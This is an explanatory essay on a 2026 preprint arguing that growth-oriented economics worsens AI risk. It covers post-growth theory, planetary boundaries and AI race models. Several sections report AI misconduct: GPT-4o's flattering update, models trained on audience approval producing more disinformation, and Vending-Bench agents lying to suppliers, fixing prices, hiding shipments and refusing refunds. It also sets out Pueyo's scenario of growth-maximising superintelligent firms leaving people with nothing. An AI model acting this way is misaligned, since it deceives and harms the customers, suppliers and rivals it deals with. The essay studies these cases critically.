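# The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence, a 2026 study of growth and AI risk

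## What does the study claim, and what kind of study is it?

The economic alignment problem is a mismatch between what people want from artificial intelligence (AI) and what the economy rewards companies for building. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these researchers work inside an economy that does not itself serve human values, because its governments and firms treat growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year, as the goal. The paper concludes that advanced AI developed in such an economy is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks, where existential risks are those of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its proposed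 remedy comes from post-growth economics, an umbrella term for economic visions that reject GDP growth as the goal of rich countries.

### Authors, versions and status

Daniel O'Neill, the lead author, is an ecological economist. He is a professor at the University of Barcelona and a visiting professor at the University of Leeds. His co-authors are Stefano Vrizzi, Noemi Luna Carmeno, Felix Creutzig and Jefim Vogel, and the team works at institutions in Spain, the United Kingdom and Germany. O'Neill has written other papers with each of them, including one with Vogel as first author on COMPASS, a computer model of how a country's policies affect both basic needs and resource use.

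They posted the paper on 25 February 2026 on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and revised it in April. It does not appear to have come out in a journal. O'Neill's University of Leeds staff page, *Professor Daniel O'Neill*, lists it as a preprint, a paper released before a journal accepts it. The page lists two other AI papers by O'Neill and Creutzig as peer-reviewed articles, one in *The Lancet Planetary Health* and one in press at *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

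The April revision made small changes to the abstract that affect its claims. In February, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, "may require a new economics". In April they changed this to "requires new economic theories and models". The revised claim is firmer but more modest, because economists produce new theories and models every year, while a new economics would replace the discipline. They also added that post-growth ideas could "address the economic alignment problem", where the February abstract had mentioned only a reduction in AI risks.

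The strength of the wording also varies within the revised version. The abstract describes post-growth scholarship as "a strong foundation" for the economics of AGI, but near the end the authors suggest only that it "may offer a useful starting point" and say it is "far too early" for a full account. The claim about remedies is weaker in the abstract, where post-growth ideas "could" substantially reduce AI risks, than in the body, where they "would".

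The European Union funded the work through MAPS, a research project that O'Neill coordinates. *Integrating post-growth futures into major scientific assessments*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, calls for a "paradigm shift towards a post-growth approach". O'Neill had been making that case long before the current wave of AI, including in the 2013 book *Enough Is Enough*. The study therefore applies an existing framework to AI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it means the authors did not arrive at post-growth by comparing it with other ways of making AI safer.

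### What alignment means

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) begins with the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave according to human intentions or values. For an economist, the difficulty is that "human" doesn't specify whose intentions or values count. Suppose a company tells an AI system to sell more of its products, and the system starts lying to customers against the company's wishes. The system is clearly misaligned. But if the company is happy with the lying, the system is doing what its operator intends, even though the customers are no better off.

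In *Aligned with whom?*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups or society, including externalities, the costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. O'Neill and his co-authors are clearly worried about social alignment, and they add an explanation of the problem, which is that the pursuit of growth and profit makes operators' goals diverge from society's interests.

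Some support for this way of looking at the problem comes from people with no stake in post-growth economics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects to the idea that researchers can solve alignment once and then safely resume development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a view of this kind, and campaigns for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. The paper argues that nobody can understand alignment independently of the environment in which an AI system operates, and that technical alignment is one form of risk control among others. This argument allows for economic causes but doesn't single out growth, and a different critic could use it to emphasize military rivalry or weak law.

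The same work warns that the limits of alignment do not depend on anyone reaching AGI, which is relevant to O'Neill's paper too. O'Neill and his co-authors move between existing AI, with its data centres and effects on jobs, and an AGI or superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities) that might come later. A measurement of a data centre's water use is good evidence about existing AI but almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

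### Post-growth, planetary boundaries and the Doughnut

Post-growth covers several schools, including degrowth, steady-state economics and the wellbeing economy. All of them would replace GDP growth as a goal with human wellbeing, social equity and environmental sustainability. Each of these goals comes with a reason for rejecting growth.

The environmental reason is that growth has so far come with more pressure on nature, and post-growth economists doubt that cleaner technology can change this fast enough. The wellbeing reason is that extra consumption does less and less for people whose basic needs are met. Past that point, according to O'Neill and his co-authors, social relationships and other non-material things predict wellbeing much better than consumption does. On equity, they point out that markets allocate goods by ability to pay, so a bigger economy can produce more for people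 who already have plenty while others still go without.

The study's claims are contested, and many economists would not accept its premise that a society can do well without growth. Phil Mullan, in spiked's *The dystopia of a world without growth* (2026), attacks a UN-backed roadmap to a post-growth society as "a recipe for immiseration". The disagreement is largely about what happens to ordinary living standards when output stops rising.

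For the state of the environment the authors rely on planetary boundaries, a set of nine estimated limits on environmental change within which human societies can safely develop. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), which they cite, defines them through nine processes that regulate the stability, resilience and life-support functions of the planet. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine, the authors write. That count still holds after the institute's newer assessment of September 2026, its latest *Planetary Health Check*. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports how far over the line each one is:

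| State in the 2026 assessment | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity (the health of living nature); biogeochemical flows (mainly fertiliser nutrients); novel entities (synthetic chemicals, plastics and the like) |
| Increasing risk | Land-system change; freshwater change; ocean acidification |
| Not crossed | Ozone depletion; aerosol loading (fine particles in the air) |

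The Doughnut, by the economist Kate Raworth, combines these limits with social minimums in a diagram of two rings. The inner ring marks the minimums for needs such as health, education and employment, and a society in the hole in the middle leaves some of these needs unmet. The outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. The dough between the rings is where everyone has enough and the environment stays stable.

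O'Neill and his co-authors want to judge AI development by the Doughnut, and they give a worked example from another paper by O'Neill and Creutzig. In this hypothetical future, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. Precision farming reduces nutrient pollution and the pressure on land, but data centres add to carbon emissions and water use. GDP would reduce all this to one number, which would probably rise. The Doughnut has the advantage of keeping the losses visible, but someone still has to decide whether to go ahead with a technology that improves some indicators and worsens others.

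### The argument in four steps

The authors do not number their premises. In order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and the environment. The authors cite published measurements for the bad outcomes, and argue that the pursuit of growth is to blame.
2. AI takes on the aims and pressures of the economy in which companies build it. This is mostly argued, with citations for the pressures on companies.
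3. More capable AI amplifies the harm. The authors cite other researchers here and extend present trends into the future.
4. A post-growth economy would lower the risk. This is argued.

If all four are true, it makes sense to treat alignment as partly an economic problem and to look to post-growth economics for help. But some are much better supported than others.

The claim about the existing economy has the most data behind it. Besides the crossed boundaries, O'Neill's earlier research found no country that meets its citizens' basic needs at a sustainable level of resource use. But O'Neill also says on the University of Leeds page that environmental conditions are declining faster than social outcomes are improving, which means that social outcomes are improving. An economy that slowly makes people's lives better while it damages the planet is badly aligned with the environment but partly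 aligned with wellbeing, so the argument has a weaker starting point than the paper's wording suggests. The data alone also can't show that the pursuit of growth causes the harm, because someone who blames weak environmental law could cite the same figures.

"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" makes two claims about how AI takes on the economy's aims. The first is that Google, OpenAI and their competitors are in an arms race, with incentives to increase profits, collect more data and dominate markets, and that this shapes what they build. The second is about the AI system itself. The authors say they "think" that training AI on the idea of endless growth creates "a large existential threat", because a superintelligent system might keep pursuing growth and treat people as resources for its own expansion. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Researchers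 can study how companies behave under competition today, but it is much harder to get evidence on what a future superintelligence would want, so the authors' cautious wording is appropriate.

Greater capability means greater harm only if AI is pointed in a bad direction to begin with. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* accepts that AI could improve human wellbeing dramatically if companies develop it safely and everyone shares the benefits. In a companion review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill acknowledge that the field lacks probabilistic estimates and early-warning indicators for existential risk. The study judges it "likely" that a growth-oriented economy increases this risk, but has no figure for how much risk there would be under that economy or the alternative.

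The claim that a post-growth economy would be safer has the least evidence of the four. One reason is that the paper compares the actual economy, with its lobbying, rivalry and failed policies, to a design that no country with a leading AI industry has tried. That design assumes that social benefit drives technology and that strong policies limit inequality, and nearly any system looks safer when its policies work as intended. Ecological macroeconomic models, which track environmental and social outcomes along with output, could provide some test of the claim. The paper names two, EUROGREEN and COMPASS (the latter from O'Neill's own team), and says these "could be used to assess AI scenarios", but it doesn't include any such model runs.

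The argument also has a gap. If the economy is badly aligned, AI inherits the problem, and more capable AI makes it worse, then some change to the economy would help, but that change doesn't have to be giving up growth as a goal. An economist who thinks in terms of externalities might tax the harm and impose safety rules on AI companies, without trying to control GDP. O'Neill and his co-authors themselves recommend Pigouvian taxes, which make a polluter pay for the damage, and a growth-oriented government could adopt them too.

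The study lists the eight policies that appear most often in the degrowth literature: a universal basic income, shorter working time, a job guarantee, caps on income, caps on resource use, not-for-profit cooperatives, citizens' forums, and the return of resources to common ownership. All eight appear in some form in its roadmap for AI. These policies may be what is needed if AI mainly makes existing problems worse. That is plausible for unemployment or inequality, but less obvious for loss of control over a superintelligence. For that risk, the roadmap more specifically recommends aiming for enough on several measures instead of maximising one, and preferring AI tools, which leave decisions to people, over AI agents that act on their own.

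### The headline and the paper

Two days after the paper went online, Devdiscourse published a news article titled *Capitalist incentives could push AI toward catastrophic outcomes* (2026). Neither version of the abstract uses the words "capitalist" or "catastrophic", but the paper does describe massive inequality as the more likely result of AGI under capitalism, and it associates agentic AI with catastrophic risks. The headline still changes the paper's claim in two respects.

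"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" mainly criticizes growth-oriented economic systems, which are a different category from capitalist ones. Its argument would also apply to a planned economy with production targets, since that economy would pursue growth too. The headline also presents an increased risk as an outcome. A risk can increase and still be very small, and the paper gives no probabilities from which a reader could judge its size.

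The article's first sentence goes further still, suggesting that the "greatest danger" from AI may lie in the economic system rather than in faulty code. O'Neill and colleagues write that the alignment problem is "also" an economic one, and they describe AI safety as a matter of governance and political economy "as much as" a technical matter, but they do not rank the economic danger above the technical one. They also praise Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it, and this suggests that they consider the design of AI systems important.

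### What the authors measured

The paper has charts, equations and a statistical supplement, but they do not test empirically whether the problem named in its title exists. The new statistical work consists of trend lines fitted to past data, shown beside published growth forecasts, and a regression that relates satisfaction and meaning at work to exposure to automation. The Doughnut chart combines existing global data for 2022 with the hypothetical AI scenario.

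The paper is best read as a perspective, an argument about causes with a few data analyses alongside it. None of its calculations compares AI from a growth-oriented economy with AI from any other kind, and it is hard to see how a direct comparison could have been made, since no post-growth country is building frontier AI. Evidence on the causes has to come from narrower comparisons, such as whether developers cut more corners when competition increases, or whether systems with a single measure to maximise behave worse than systems with several thresholds to meet.

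## Would AI built in a growth economy come to pursue growth itself?

O'Neill and colleagues warn that if companies develop AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". They add that the opportunity cost of this growth "could be humanity itself".

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* refers in one place to training AI "to pursue" growth, in another to training it "on the idea of" growth, and in a third to an AI "tasked with maximising GDP". A developer trains a model, but a customer usually gives it its tasks, and the two can have very different aims. Growth could become an AI system's goal by three routes. On the training route, which is the literal reading, the developer rewards the system for growth until it learns to aim at it. On the instruction route, the system has no such aim of its own,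 but the firm using it tells it to make money. On the selection route, nobody chooses growth, but firms that don't grow disappear along with their AI, until most of the remaining systems serve growth.

### What developers reward in training

Developers train a current language model in roughly three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Then people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the kind of answer those people prefer. Finally, the model practises on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests.

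GDP appears in none of these. A model is trained on a great deal of text that presents growth as good, and it may repeat that attitude when asked, but it is also trained on the degrowth literature. Learning to predict what economists write is also very different from acting to increase output. O'Neill and his co-authors don't explain how the economy's goal would get from the training text, or from company boards, into what the model is rewarded for.

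Commercial pressure can influence a model through users' ratings, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a review the following month, the company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

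OpenAI had trained the model partly to please its users, as any company selling subscriptions has reason to do, and the model learned to please them in ways that were bad for them. This is quite different from learning to pursue exponential growth. A charity that used the same feedback buttons would probably have got the same result. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid that result, because a chatbot that flatters everyone is bad publicity.

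Future training could reward profit more directly. Researchers have built simulated online stores, supermarkets and vending machines for AI models to run, and *AutoVend* (2026) reports that the evaluations score a model mainly by its accumulated economic results. A computer can check a bank balance as easily as a sum, so a developer could also use these simulations for training. Even then, the target would be one firm's profit, not growth. A firm can double its profit by taking customers from a rival while GDP hardly changes.

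### Tuning models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each write competing sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personas, who each read two pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated this with campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, using 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing in each case.

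To measure harm, they had GPT-4o compare each message with the source material and flag problems such as false product claims. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the version of training that included comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
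| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

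The abstract makes the effect sound larger and more consistent than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The sales figure means that customers chose the trained Llama's pitch in 56.3% of contests, where an even match would be 50%. The rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in every 300. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

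Two of the results also fit badly with the idea that a model gives up honesty to get ahead. Qwen's sales barely rose, yet its misrepresentation rate went up by more than a third. Llama gained more attention on social media while its disinformation fell. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help settle that.

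Still, the customers' preferences carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 cases in a test. If people prefer slightly misleading pitches, a firm that trains a model on their choices will get a slightly misleading model, even if it doesn't intend to.

The link to growth is less clear, because the same thing happened in the election task. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about a quarter in both models, although there was no product to sell or profit to make. Candidates compete for votes in any democracy, and O'Neill and his co-authors want more democracy in a post-growth society. All three tasks involve competing for an audience's approval, which isn't limited to growth economies.

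### Telling models to make money

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best-known experiment on the instruction route, was originally designed to test whether a model could stay coherent over a very long task. It gave the model a simulated vending machine to run, a job made up of many simple steps. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Its instructions state that its primary goal is to maximise profits and that only the final bank balance counts.

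In another version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location and each gets its own score. *Andon Labs*, a web summary of the company's work for Anthropic, describes an Arena prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. This threat adds a crude form of market selection to the instructions.

In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs compares the money models made on their own with how they behaved. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

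| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

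In one of its more elaborate lies, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. It also claimed that a three-week relationship had lasted months.

An instruction to make a profit can therefore lead a model to behave dishonestly, but it doesn't have to. These models had the same reward in the simulation, and the one that earned the most did so without lying. The difference must come largely from how OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI built and trained their models, which is the technical side of alignment.

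Among the Claude models, honesty does seem to have reduced earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, though it still joined some cartels. The next model, Fable 5, went back to lying about rival quotes and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other simulations. A customer who looked only at the bank balance would have had a reason to avoid Opus 4.8. The same customer would now pick GPT-6 Astra, so selection by profit doesn't always favour the worst behaviour.

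The cartels pose another problem for the study. A cartel profits by keeping prices high, and people usually buy less at higher prices. An AI system that fixes prices raises its owner's profit at the expense of total output, so it would do a poor job of promoting economic growth.

Losses may be a stronger pressure than the hope of profit. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues gave AI agents businesses to run in a simulation where many went bankrupt. They found that the pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the options open to an agent in trouble are often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. This pressure could remain in a post-growth economy, since businesses would still run out of money.

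Real shops are a much harder test. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. *Project Vend* (2025), the company's report, describes how close the model came to success and the curious ways it failed. Andon Labs now lets models start real businesses, and the shops on display at *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made between zero and four sales each and were all losing money. In all of these tests, a person told the model to make a profit, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would pursue profit unasked, and even less about a superintelligence that pursued growth against its owners' wishes.

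### Pueyo's thought experiment

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) makes an older and more careful argument for the selection route. Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, so every system understands its goal and keeps to it. Superintelligence then arrives in a neoliberal economy, where governments see their main job as creating and supporting markets and otherwise not intervening.

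Pueyo starts from the view, which several schools of economics share, that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth rate. The managers' wishes matter less here than a process like natural selection. Firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, whatever anyone intended. Growth depends heavily on retained earnings, the money a firm keeps after it has paid everyone else, so selection favours the firms that keep the most. For all firms together, with *Y* for output, *W* for wages, *H* for dividends and interest paid to households, *D* for depreciation (the wearing out of equipment) and *T* for net taxes, retained earnings are:

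*RE = Y − W − H − D − T*

Payments from one firm to another cancel out in the total. With nearly unlimited technology and almost no political limits, selection pushes *Y* up and everything after it down.

Output rises because superintelligent firms get more from each unit of energy and material. Firms that maximise growth would use the energy and material they save to produce more rather than to reduce their environmental impact, and Pueyo expects widespread ecological disruption. Depreciation falls because firms make equipment last longer, at least where competition doesn't force them to keep replacing it.

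Wages go to zero if machines are cheaper than people. Pueyo doesn't assume they will be, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while computers need scarce minerals. If people keep their jobs, increasingly skilful advertising makes them want to buy more and so to work more, and their pay drops to the minimum they need to survive and work. Senior managers also lose their jobs to AI.

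Most surprisingly, even the owners of capital lose out in this argument. A firm that pays dividends has less left to grow with than a firm that pays none. Over time, firms with no effective owner, or firms owned only by other firms, outcompete the rest, and payments to households fall towards zero. Owners once helped decide where money should go, but automated trading is taking over that role. Pueyo compares people who live off such firms to parasites, which in nature survive high death rates by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do. Governments negotiate taxes with the firms and spend much of their effort on surveillance and coercion.

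In the end, hardly anyone has money to spend, so firms mostly sell to one another for investment that serves no purpose, though GDP might still be rising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a tiny share of a vastly richer economy would be a fortune. Pueyo answers that a tiny share buys very little if food stays scarce and its price climbs.

It's a clever argument, because it needs no malicious AI and no programming mistake. But it rests on some heavy assumptions.

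The biggest assumption is that governments won't intervene. A government that taxed automated firms and paid everyone an income would stop the process. Pueyo replies that globalisation makes it hard to take power back from markets, that nobody knows how to write rules for software, and that competition would make payments to people unstable. The second point is weaker now that the European Union has an AI Act, though passing a law is easier than making it work. The other two are serious concerns, but they make regulation difficult rather than impossible.

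The role of retained earnings is also open to doubt. Many fast-growing firms, including the leading AI developers, have grown on money from outside investors, who expect a return. A firm that had promised never to pay its investors would struggle to attract any. Pueyo could say that a sufficiently advanced firm wouldn't need outside money, but the conclusion would then depend even more on extremely advanced technology.

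Pueyo describes the AI as aligned with the growth of the firm, but an AI that obeyed human shareholders who wanted an income would pay dividends. Owners would lose out only if competition destroyed the firms that still act on their wishes. That could take a long time, and meanwhile the owners would have votes, lawyers and good reason to object. Pueyo is hopeful that the rich may support change once they see that they are not safe either.

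Pueyo admits that it's unclear whether an economy full of growth-maximising firms would itself grow as fast as possible. Even here, each firm's AI serves that firm's expansion, which isn't quite the same as pursuing growth of the whole economy.

### Would another economy avoid the problem?

Korinek and Balwit give two examples that help show the economy's role. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to make it fair. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and still makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the system doesn't do what its operator wants. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. His system does what he wants but harms society, which is a failure of social alignment.

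A different economy might change Mark's mind by taxing the harm or making engagement less profitable, but it wouldn't help Ted much. Korinek and Balwit identify three sources of direct failure: operators may not know what they really want, they may fail to convey it to the system, or the system may not turn the goal into the right actions. A workers' cooperative or a planning ministry would face all three. The GPT-4o update is mostly like Ted's case, because OpenAI didn't want the model to flatter users. The vending machine operators that lied are harder to place, since their instructions stressed profit above everything else.

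Other writers besides O'Neill and his co-authors blame the economy. In July 2026 Dave Rollo made a version of the claim for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which campaigns for an economy of stable size, and Nick Couldry made another in *Jacobin* that November. Anyone who makes such a claim has to address the objection that misalignment can arise under every economic system.

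The history of planned economies supports that reply. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a blog essay, describes how Soviet drivers went without windscreen wipers in 1989 because thieves stole them and the planners had no good way of knowing how many replacements to order. Factories could have made the replacements. The planners were in theory free to aim directly at people's needs, but they still failed to meet them. The essay compares this with the American opioid crisis, in which Purdue Pharma, doctors, pharmacies and consultants all had reasons to keep selling the addictive painkiller OxyContin. Its author calls capitalism "fundamentally misaligned" but would still rather live with that than with the planners' problem.

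One of the essay's readers objected that the market had worked as designed in the opioid crisis, since it gave people what they were willing to pay for. On this view, the problem starts with people, who often want things that are bad for them. The users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery are an example, and they would still like it in a post-growth economy.

Even if every economic system can produce misaligned AI, some may produce it more often than others. An economy in which firms can profit from harming others will have more people in Mark's position than one that makes firms pay for the harm. This is a good reason to take the study's concern about incentives seriously, but it supports a claim about social alignment. The fear that a superintelligence would treat people as raw material is mainly a fear of direct failure, since no operator wants to become raw material. Pueyo's scenario is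 the exception, because the AI systems do what the firms' growth requires and people still lose everything, but it can happen only if governments allow it.

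## Does competition for profit make AI developers take more risk?

O'Neill and colleagues write that the incentives driving AI development, "competition, profit, speed", are "misaligned with safety, ethics, and sustainability". The paper gives no evidence for this claim and treats the three incentives as a single group, though they don't always occur together. A monopoly can pursue profit without hurrying because it has no close rivals, and two government laboratories can race each other without making a profit. If the danger comes mostly from racing, giving up growth would lower the risk only to the extent that it stopped the race.

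O'Neill and his co-authors also blame accelerationism, an ideology which holds that the way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is to intensify both. Effective accelerationism, the Silicon Valley version, promotes fast and unconstrained technological development, especially of AI. According to the study, its followers believe that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, and that human wants are infinite. They also want a feedback loop between intelligence and energy use that drives both towards infinity. The faith in markets concerns the researchers most, and they compare it to managing 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

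*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* bases its account of accelerationism mainly on the movement's own newsletter and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. These show what accelerationists believe, but not that their beliefs determine what OpenAI or Google builds. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But people can end up in a race that none of them believes in, and game theory offers a simple explanation of how.

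### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

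A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at total safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.008. It would also face a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it would lose 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the developer makes the cut. Its rival makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.625. At that point winning is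 worth only 0.5 more than losing, so the gain and the loss from another 0.01 cut would both be 0.005.

Neither developer has gained from this. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 37.5%, and each developer's expected payoff has fallen from 0.6 to 0.375.

In general, safety settles at *s = μ/(en)* when *μ* is smaller than *en*, and at 1 otherwise. The table applies this formula to a few other cases.

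| Developers (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.417 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Adding a third developer or increasing enmity makes every developer less careful. But in the last two rows competition does no harm, because either the developers care too little about losing to take more risk, or their skills vary so much that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

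If the two developers in the first row could see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 37.5% to about 59%, because a leader with a close rival drops most of its precautions. AI companies publish test scores with nearly every release, so they are probably closer to this case than to the one where developers can't see each other's capabilities.

Profit isn't in the formula and can affect the result only through *e*, which rises if losing the race means losing a fortune. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reworks the model for firms on this basis and adds a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less bad. But hatred, fear or national pride would also raise *e*.

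### How strong is the pull of the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of AI companies' haste comes from wanting to win. In Gan's model, three companies go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every company's stake. Each company would go too fast even without a prize, because it counts only its own part of that loss.

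Racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of this gap disappears. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65%. That average drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

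These figures depend on an assumed scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes companies race that fast. The contest has to explain the speed because the other incentives in the model are too weak to do so. The result is an estimate of how much companies would have to want the prize if the scenario were true.

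The model is more useful for comparing remedies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Even a rule that made every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would, in the model, lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

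Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose between Safe and Unsafe development over several rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than people facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A player's general attitude to risk made no clear difference either.

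In later, exploratory analyses, the opponent's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Among players who had just played Safe, those who were behind took more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

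### What the companies have done

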